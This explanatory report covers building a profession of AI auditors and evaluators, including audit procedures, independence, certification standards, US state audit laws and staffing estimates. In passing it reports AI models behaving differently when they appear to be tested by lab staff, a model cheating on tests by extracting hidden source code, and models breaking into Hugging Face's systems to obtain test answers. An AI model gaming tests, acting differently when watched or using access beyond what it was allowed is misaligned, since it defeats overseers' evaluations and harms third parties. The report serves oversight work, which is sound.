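# Building a profession of AI auditors and evaluators

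## What AI auditors and evaluators do, and what a profession would add

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. AI evaluation is the narrower job of testing what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Both fall under AI assurance. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews with practitioners and experts, defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system deserves trust. Auditors and evaluators work in specialist non-profits, consultancies, accounting firms, government institutes and the AI companies themselves. Much of the public argument about them concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

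Demand for outside auditors grew quickly in 2026. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, credits three US states with laying the legal groundwork in its briefing *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. There is still no agreement on who is qualified to do this work.

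### Testing a model

Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion on whether its next model could help someone break into a computer network. The developer and the evaluator first agree on terms, including what the evaluator can test and publish. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development) as well as the final candidates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could publish their pre-release findings only after OpenAI had reviewed and perhaps redacted them. They needed no permission to publish tests they ran independently on the released model.

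Next the evaluator turns the worry into scored tasks. For example, the model might have to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it, inside a sealed-off network where it can do no damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says evaluators should write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a trial.

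The evaluator then tries to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is harmless, or only that the evaluator failed to bring out its abilities. So the evaluator tries better prompts, adds software tools, allows repeated attempts and sometimes trains the model further on the task. If the company permits it, the evaluator also tests a version without safety guardrails to get some idea of the worst case if the guardrails fail.

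Evaluators need to read scores with suspicion, because a model's answers can depend on who it appears to be talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only that apparent person. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to be an AI lab employee, though the effect was small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so evaluators have no easy way to spot the problem.

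All this effort produces a modest conclusion. Brundage and colleagues give an example: in three weeks of testing through the company's programming interface, the evaluators found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Each qualifier limits the claim, and another month or deeper access might have turned up such evidence. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch trouble that starts while a company is still using the model internally. Readers also can't tell from the conclusion what the company would have done with a bad result.

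### Auditing a company

Auditors handle that last matter. Suppose the same developer has published a safety policy that says it will hold back any model that scores above a set level on cyberattack tests until it has safeguards in place. An auditor checks whether the company followed that policy.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to confidential information and a view of the whole company, did not yet exist in December 2025. They proposed a procedure adapted from auditing in other industries. It begins with a contract that fixes the scope and the auditor's responsibilities. The auditor discloses any financial ties to the company and settles the criteria, which may come from the law, industry standards or the company's own promises.

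The auditor then gathers evidence by reading internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and the log of release decisions, and by interviewing the staff who made those decisions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the interviews matter most, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask about them is no better off than one with no documents. The audit team also repeats some of the company's own capability tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use.

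The company then sees a draft and may correct factual errors and add context. The auditor records the company's objections so that the company cannot privately negotiate weaker findings. The final report states the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them. The full text goes to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If the company later makes a material change to the model or its safeguards, the conclusions lapse until someone has reviewed the system again.

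Under this plan, auditors would typically conclude that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit would take months and cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a lighter one that relies on what the company tells the auditors. They stress that these figures are rough guesses. Even the more expensive audit would miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe two higher levels of assurance meant to catch deliberate deception, but consider neither feasible yet.

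The two jobs therefore call for different ways of thinking. An evaluator has to be good at eliciting behaviour from an AI system, while an auditor has to judge whether people did what they said they would, using the evaluator's result as one piece of evidence among many.

The distinction has caused confusion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a clarification asking people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, which it had examined for OpenAI and Anthropic. It said the exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations. They were covered by a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to considering its results before release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. In the GPT-4 case, the testers could not train the model further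 and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

That statement is now out of date. Brundage and colleagues count METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors for a first round of embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work within the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Evaluators are meanwhile moving towards working as auditors do. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from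 Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, proposes that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims.

### Who counts as an outsider, and who vouches for them

Auditors in most industries classify assessments by how independent the assessor is of the company. In a first-party assessment the company examines itself, and in a second-party assessment it hires someone else to do so. Groves and colleagues call an assessment third-party only if the assessor has no contract with the company; a government might appoint the assessor instead. Brundage and colleagues accept an independent auditor paid by the company as a third party, at least at the lower levels of assurance, provided that the payment does not depend on the findings.

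By the stricter definition, an assessor who signs an agreement with OpenAI is a second party, however the press release describes it. Groves and colleagues concede that the boundary blurs in practice and that people call both kinds of work "independent". A reader who sees that word in an audit report still needs to find out who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

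Certification recognises that a person has shown a defined competence, usually by training and an examination, while accreditation recognises that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify. Accreditation normally comes from an official body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service in Britain. Companies can also obtain certificates for a product or a management system, but these don't show how skilled any individual auditor is. AI auditing probably needs both certification of individuals and accreditation of organisations. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that any one person could master the technical, legal and risk-management sides of the work, and preferred teams of specialists. Certification can recognise the competence of one member of such a team, while accreditation would assess whether the team as a whole has the skills it needs.

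### What established professions have

Sociologists and practitioners disagree about what makes an occupation a profession, but a few features recur in medicine, law, accounting and engineering. AI auditing has partial versions of some of them.

| Mark of a profession | AI auditing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A defined body of knowledge | In outline only. Practitioners name the same broad subjects and disagree about how to apply them; Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. |
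| A training route | No agreed one. Courses and fellowships exist, but none is the accepted way in. |
| An entry test | Several certificates compete. Nobody needs one to use the title "AI auditor". |
| A code of conduct | A beginning. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers conflicts of interest, payment and freedom of method. |
| A power to expel | None that covers the field. An issuer can cancel its own certificate, but the holder can carry on working. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. |

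The first row matters most, since nobody can write a syllabus or an examination for a subject that has no agreed content. The best count of how scattered the methods are comes from *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of system integration audits, which examine how a model works with the data, software and people around it. Aerospace has had such audits since the 1960s. The researchers followed PRISMA-ScR, a reporting checklist for reviews that map a field instead of pooling its results. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After discarding duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the rest by hand and kept 58.

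Those 58 documents contain more than 28 different approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 different qualities, from technical performance to trust. Fewer than 5% cite an established standard or certification. About two thirds set out a concept or proposal for an audit instead of applying an existing method. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and most of those don't specify the position, qualifications or skills an auditor should have. Nearly three quarters rely on an internal approach, often because only insiders have access to the data and the model. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where outside auditors must complete set training in AS9100, the aerospace standard for quality management.

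These figures come from the research literature on one type of audit, and the searches ended before the activity of 2025 and 2026. The reviewers also excluded standards published by the standards bodies ISO and IEEE, and academic databases tend to miss the work firms do for paying clients. Auditors may well work more methodically than this research indicates. Still, the literature contains no settled method to teach.

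Nuclear inspectors have a more clearly defined task than AI auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs them to confirm that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, mainly by checking that the uranium and plutonium a state has declared is still where it should be. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count, weigh and measure. The agency has set in advance how much missing material would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Recruits take an introductory course in safeguards, the agency's name for these checks. Inspectors' right to enter a plant rests on agreements that states sign with the agency, in most cases because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to. AI auditors have no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold, and AI models, unlike plutonium, can behave differently when they are being tested.

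A profession would mainly let people rely on an audit without knowing the auditor. Groves and colleagues point out that companies looking for assurance providers have little evidence on which to judge them, and a member of the public reading a redacted summary has even less. A shared method would let readers compare one company's report with another's. An entry test would screen out some incompetent auditors, and auditors who could be expelled would have something to lose by signing a bad report.

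There are reasons to be cautious about creating a profession. Some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues feared that standards would narrow what assessors look at, and others that certification would do little to improve the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature practices, which is a risk while the tests keep changing. Financial auditing shows that a profession doesn't always prevent failures. Enron's auditors belonged to a licensed profession with examinations, a code of conduct and state boards that could revoke their licenses, and the company's accounts were still fraudulent. Brundage and colleagues trace failures of this kind to auditors who got most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies roughly 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit may be hard to keep in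 AI auditing because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

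## The work that audit laws create and the people available to do it

Illinois is the only US state that has ordered frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits. Massachusetts may soon adopt much more demanding rules, unless its bill lapses. The number of auditors and evaluators needed depends heavily on which state's approach other lawmakers copy. Few people can do this work, and some of the best candidates already work for the companies they would be checking.

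### What each measure requires

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, update it every year and undergo an annual independent audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act also has rules on accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that promised little should have an easy audit. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes this as a fairly light requirement, though stronger than any earlier measure.

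California's SB 1047, an earlier attempt to require audits, failed in 2024, and the state's newer laws on verification organisations and auditor registration deal with who may audit. New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to hire an auditor, but lawmakers dropped that provision before the governor signed the act. In Illinois, NetChoice and two other technology groups argued that the bill's audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls that argument weak and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The objection is partly circular, since few people will train as frontier auditors until some company has to buy an audit. But Illinois has mandated annual audits, and the profession needed to carry them out barely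 exists.

The Massachusetts proposal is part of the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It would require annual audits of whether companies comply with their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private or non-profit bodies approved to assess AI developers, would get advance access to models and could question the companies and make recommendations. Ben Snyder of Encode, an advocacy group, told Irwin that the proposal is stronger than any AI safety regulation now in force. Anthropic supports the evaluations (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*), while OpenAI has raised objections (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

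The bill may well die when the session ends on 5 January 2027, because unfinished bills do not carry over. The House passed its version, which had no frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July 2026. The Senate passed a version with those provisions on 24 July, and six negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. One of the House negotiators said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, but one of the senators was optimistic.

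In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of how the largest AI companies monitor and reduce risk. For the largest frontier developers, auditors would have to judge both whether those practices are good enough and whether the company follows them. This is harder than the Illinois audit because people have not agreed on a standard for "good enough". Safety advocates and AI companies both praised the audit section, but Irwin expects the bill to fail in this Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting another bill, under which the government would do some of the verification itself while IVOs build capacity.

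The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the nearest deadline, 31 December. It asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments, so she has an interest in the matter. The gap also makes it impossible to work out how many people the accord requires. If a consultant's one-week visit and a team's three-month investigation would both satisfy it, companies can decide how much work to commission.

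Developers have also made promises. OpenAI has a pilot with embedded evaluators, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, it was announced that six METR staff would get this kind of access. Embedded evaluators stay longer than four weeks, so the arrangement takes up a lot of scarce evaluators' time.

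### Who is available

Many people who work in AI assurance may never have tested a frontier model. In 2024 the British government estimated that about 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in the UK, which would be more than enough for every frontier developer in the world if they all had the right skills. They were spread over 524 firms, of which only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The estimate covered assurance for every kind of AI, so it included people who check recruitment tools for bias or document banks' credit models. They may be very good at their jobs without ever having tried to get a frontier model to break into a network.

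Desai thinks that a background in assurance or technical evaluation doesn't automatically qualify someone to assess a whole AI system. Some of the 12,500 could therefore join a team that audits a company. Far fewer could run a capability evaluation, and we can't tell from the total how many.

There is no reliable count of the people who could do this work. Their main employers, besides the AI developers themselves, include METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Another non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), designs standards for audits, which may make future auditors more useful but does not supply teams of them now. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a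 very small one".

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article about METR's recruiting problems. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money, but a shortage of people held it back. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

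These 35 people already have plenty of work without an audit law. In June they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, including by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to help investigate. Barnes had already complained in May, in a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, that METR and other independent organisations were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. New legal duties would add to this backlog.

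METR has tried paying more. In 2024 it advertised a research scientist post at $158,000 to $365,000 a year. By March 2026 it was offering $285,548 to $503,116 for a research post on its technical staff, according to a copy of the advertisement on the job board Jobera (2026). If the two posts are comparable, the bottom of the range rose by about 80% and the top by 38%. METR's careers page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" (METR). But METR has no shares to offer, and shares at a frontier developer can be worth much more than the salary.

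METR's president, Chris Painter, is more hopeful. He told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. This fits Barnes's account, since people may turn down evaluator jobs today because evaluators have so little power. No audit law has yet tested this forecast. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, also thinks the shortage can be overcome, though she told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask".

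Painter's plan depends on recruiting from the developers, and some of this is already happening. Barnes came from OpenAI. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he joined METR because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. These two examples show that the same people can do both jobs, though not how much the workforces overlap. Each such move adds an outside evaluator but takes someone from a company's own safety team, so the total increases only if new people are trained.

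Recruiting auditors from developers also makes independence harder to maintain. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic. METR refuses donations from frontier company employees, but that policy doesn't address friendships or ties to former colleagues.

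Gyges is a harsh critic, and a conflict with one developer need not stop a person from auditing others. A former Anthropic researcher could examine Google, for example. Larger organisations deal with such conflicts by assigning someone else. An organisation of 35 may have nobody else with the right skills, so fewer people are available to examine any one company than one would expect from the headcount.

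### An illustrative headcount

This example illustrates how much work one developer might require each year, using team sizes and durations that are assumptions and do not come from any law. Each developer gets three evaluations a year, as in the Massachusetts proposal, and one audit. If each evaluation takes 6 people 4 weeks, the three take 72 person-weeks. If the audit takes 8 people 6 weeks, it adds 48, for a total of 120 person-weeks per developer each year.

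Field staff also need time for leave, training, developing new tests and waiting for the next job to start. The example allows each person 30 deployable weeks a year. The number of staff is then:

field staff = developers × person-weeks per developer ÷ deployable weeks per person

For 10 developers this gives 10 × 120 ÷ 30 = 40 people, and for 25 it gives 100. Each developer takes up four people's field time for the year. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

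| Change to the example | Person-weeks per developer | Staff for 10 developers | Staff for 25 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 40 | 100 |
| Annual audit only, no evaluations | 48 | 16 | 40 |
| One evaluation a year | 72 | 24 | 60 |
| Six evaluations a year | 192 | 64 | 160 |
| Evaluation teams of 4 | 96 | 32 | 80 |
| Evaluations last 8 weeks | 192 | 64 | 160 |
| Audit team of 4 | 96 | 32 | 80 |
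| Audit lasts 12 weeks | 168 | 56 | 140 |
| 20 deployable weeks per person | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| 40 deployable weeks per person | 120 | 30 | 75 |

The number of staff needed rises in direct proportion to the number of developers, so a law's definition of a frontier developer matters as much as any of its provisions on audits. The next most important factor is how often evaluations take place. For 10 developers, an annual audit on the Illinois pattern would need 16 people, and the four-monthly evaluations that Massachusetts is considering would add 24. Doubling the evaluation work would therefore increase the total by 60%, compared with 40% for doubling the audit work.

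Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. Each developer would need 12 people if it had six evaluations a year, a 12-week audit and 20 deployable weeks per person, so 25 developers would need 300 people. Ten developers would need 18 people in total if each had one evaluation a year, the original 6-week audit and 40 deployable weeks per person. These combinations are deliberately extreme, but nobody has yet run a mandatory frontier audit that would narrow the range.

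Six weeks is probably too short for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues, in the proposal described earlier, expected one to take months and cost $1 million or more. The cost in the example is at least of the right order of magnitude. At 30 deployable weeks a year, 48 person-weeks amount to 1.6 years of one person's employment, or between about $460,000 and $800,000 at METR's advertised pay, before computing, lawyers, management and other overheads. But a larger team can't always make up for a shorter visit, because auditors have to wait for documents and the company's staff have other work besides answering questions.

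If all 35 people at METR did only this fieldwork, they could cover eight developers. But some of them manage, recruit or do research, and METR would have to give up most of its present work. Money would be a much smaller obstacle, which supports Barnes's point that the limit is people. At METR's rates, salaries would come to between $11 million and $20 million a year for 40 field staff, and at most $50 million for 100.

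The averages also assume that the work arrives evenly through the year. If all 10 developers needed an evaluation in the same four weeks, 60 people would be needed at once, compared with 40 in the example. If all 10 audits were due at the same time, 80 would be needed. Lawmakers could avoid this by staggering companies' deadlines, but the White House accord sets one deadline for everyone.

The example assumes that one audit satisfies every government. If Illinois, Massachusetts and the European Union each required their own, every extra audit would take another 48 person-weeks per developer, or 16 more people for 10 developers. Governments could save a lot of scarce labour by accepting each other's audit reports where the criteria overlap.

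AI might do some of the work. If it halved the labour in every evaluation, the staff needed for 10 developers would fall from 40 people to 28. That seems plausible for running tests and sorting through the results, but less so for deciding what to test. When METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Design is hard for people too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Evaluators may therefore need to spend any time they save on running tests on designing better ones.

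### A staffing estimate for comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give one of the few staffing estimates for a specific kind of frontier audit, the comprehension audit. They worry that AI now writes so much of developers' code that the people in charge may no longer understand it. Outside auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, and those people could not use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part of the work, the developer would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody could.

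The proposed pilot at a single developer would include at least 22 of these audits. Bodkin and colleagues chose that number to give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming that one piece of work in ten would fail. If the failure rate is *p* and the auditors pick *n* pieces of work at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is just over 90% when *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 22.

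Two auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works and then do two audits a week together. The 22 audits would take 11 weeks at that rate, so the pilot would last about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's, not counting the work of onboarding the auditors and giving them access. Auditors would do most of the work, and they are the scarcer group.

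Two people working for 13 weeks is 26 person-weeks per developer, a little over half the 48 for the company audit in the illustrative example. Adding one such round a year would raise the number of people needed from 40 to 49 for 10 developers, and from 100 to 122 for 25 developers. It makes sense that a comprehension audit needs fewer person-weeks, because the auditors examine only whether people understand selected pieces of work. They do not test what the model can do or check whether the company followed its whole safety policy. Both figures are untested, since nobody has carried out the pilot.

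The number of comprehension audits depends on how rare a failure the auditors want to catch. If one piece of work in twenty would fail, they need 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. Those audits would take about 49 person-weeks, as much as the whole company audit in the example. Regular checks would also take far more work than a single pilot. For a company where one piece of work in four would fail, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits every quarter, which would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure each time. Over a year, including one two-week introduction for the auditors, these audits take 72 person-weeks per developer, the same as all three capability evaluations.

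Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to be as technically qualified as subject experts, and new people to rotate in periodically so that the same auditors don't always examine the same team. Each newcomer needs another two weeks of introduction before doing any audits. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must understand the work well enough to conduct the interview and defend their grade themselves. METR is already trying to hire most of the people who can do that.

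## The skills an audit team needs and how fast they go out of date

Frontier auditors are hard to hire partly because the work requires a mix of skills that hardly any one person has. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team has to match the developer's team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart among the auditors. A small non-profit could never do this for a company with thousands of employees, but the rule is still useful for spotting gaps in a team.

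### What each task requires

An evaluator who designs a test has to make sure that a model can pass it only by having the ability being tested. This is easy to get wrong. τ-bench tests AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions using software tools) on customer-service tasks. In its original version, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A good designer tries such trivial strategies before trusting any score. The designer also needs to hold back some tasks, so that the final score comes from problems nobody could have tuned the agent to solve. Hugging Face cites *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that 12 of 17 agent benchmarks had no adequate set of held-back tasks.

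Elicitation takes engineering skill and a lot of trial and error. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and try again. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Both results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that initially tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. Its researchers also found that making models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases. An evaluator who relies on more computing alone may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

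The statistician on the team decides how many times to repeat a test and which number to report. On τ-bench, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times out of eight. If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, the second figure would be 0.6^8, or less than 2%. The 25% suggests that the agent did some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Which number to report depends on what the audit is meant to find out. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs eight successes out of eight, but one in eight may be enough for someone attacking a computer network. Running everything eight times would also raise HAL's original bill from about $40,000 to $320,000.

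Someone then has to read the logs, which record each step an agent took. The HAL team found from its logs that one τ-bench scaffold leaked test data, and removed that scaffold in December 2025. On two other benchmarks, about 40% of runs contained errors in the test environment, so some low scores may have had little to do with the agent. Log readers need to know software well enough to distinguish cheating, such as METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, from a fault in the test environment.

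A security specialist judges whether a simulated attack would work on a real network, and also has to keep the model inside the simulation. The break-in at Hugging Face showed what can happen when a model gets out. The audit team also needs its own defences because it holds confidential material about the developer's models.

The team also needs experts in other subjects, depending on the risk. A biologist can say whether an answer that sounds expert would help someone in a laboratory, which a software engineer usually can't. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." They give the example of AI systems that allocate housing, for which a sociologist who knows how bias works in the housing market may be the best person to define a fairness test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*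 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing accessibility in which people with disabilities join the team and try the product at home and at work.

Auditors who interview staff need enough technical knowledge to notice an evasive answer and enough distance to report it. Embedded auditors may struggle to keep that distance. Chiodo worries that they will go to staff drinks on Friday nights and make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

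The difficult part of checking governance records is judging their quality. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its AI. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could comply with some of the standard's criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount. A useful auditor can therefore tell whether a risk assessment is any good, since anyone can confirm that one exists.

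Finally, someone on the team writes a conclusion that goes no further than the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to recognise when their results do not support a conclusion, and to say so when no reliable method exists for answering the question they were asked. This takes some courage when the client, a regulator and the press all want a yes or no.

### Three areas of competence

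The interviews by Groves and colleagues, published in July 2025, remain the best evidence of how practitioners see these skills. The 15 interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, members of standards bodies and people who train or certify others. They broadly agreed on three areas of competence: technical fluency, law and policy, and risk management.

Technical fluency meant above all data science and statistics. One auditor had worked with data scientists from finance, where banks have long checked the models they use to measure risk, and found that their methods also worked on other kinds of AI. Part of the legal skill is turning a statute's wording into a specification that an engineer can test. Risk managers know how to find and rank threats to an organisation. They also tend to know the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying one out, which matters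 for independence.

The interviewees preferred teams of specialists, but such teams are hard to assemble. The right specialists depend on the claims being examined, and a team often can't tell at the start which ones it will need. Groves and colleagues also object that some firms can't afford so many hires. And specialists are useful together only if they understand each other. If a lawyer can't explain a legal test to a statistician, the statistician will measure the wrong thing.

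The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these skills. Several who had worked in fields such as financial services said that "audit" has a specific regulatory meaning and that people should not use it loosely, while others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. They also disagreed about what counts as an evaluation. Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that everyone would call AI assurance. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how many practitioners hold each view, and some interviewees had a stake in the answer because their organisations train or certify auditors.

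### What the competence frameworks ask for

The most detailed rules so far apply to a narrower job, certifying companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2025) published these rules for certification bodies in July 2025 as standard 42006. The certificates cover a company's procedures and do not directly assess what its models can do. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls this a new certification market, which is why the standard sets out its own competence criteria.

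A checklist for certification bodies, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's national accreditation board, reproduces the criteria. An auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
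- ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor
- continuing professional development.

Team leaders must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, supervised by someone who has already done three under ISO/IEC 42001. Hardly anyone had done three of those when the standard came out, so until 2027 certification bodies can instead accept three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. Other new audit professions will probably need a similar concession, because few people will have the experience required to supervise at first.

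The standard also divides the required knowledge between individuals and the team, much as the British and American interviewees recommended. Every auditor must know about AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. The team as a whole must cover machine learning, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and software development, and must be able to trace a harmful incident to the part of the management system that failed.

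None of this requires anyone to get a model to show its full ability. Someone could qualify with several years in data protection, one year working on a credit-scoring model, three days of training and some earlier audits of factory quality systems. The certification body would still have to match the team's skills to the client's kind of AI. This may be adequate for checking a company's procedures, but it would be a poor way to choose the people who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

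Kalkar and colleagues propose a list much closer to an evaluator's work, though it has no legal force. The table compares it with the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006. Those rules build on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which covers ordinary audit skills such as interviewing.

| Task | ISO/IEC 42006 | Kalkar and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test | No requirement to design model tests | Yes, including controlled experiments |
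| Elicitation | No | Partly, under adversarial testing |
| Statistics | Partly, under data science | Yes, under data science |
| Reading agents' logs | No | Not named |
| Security | Knowledge of information security where applicable | Not named |
| Subject knowledge | The client's business sector | Yes, including local knowledge |
| Interviewing | Left to the general standard | Yes |
| Checking governance records | Yes, in most detail | Partly, under risk and impact analysis |
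| Writing a conclusion | Supervised experience of audit reporting | Yes |

Neither list includes log reading, perhaps because agents are newer than most of the ideas behind the lists. It may well be the fastest-growing task, since a single agent can produce hundreds of pages of logs.

In September 2026 the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, instead described the jobs that already exist. According to Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the association drew on four years of its own surveys and on public job profiles it collected between January and July. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It based its template on a European framework for cybersecurity jobs and also looked at how the World Anti-Doping Agency describes roles.

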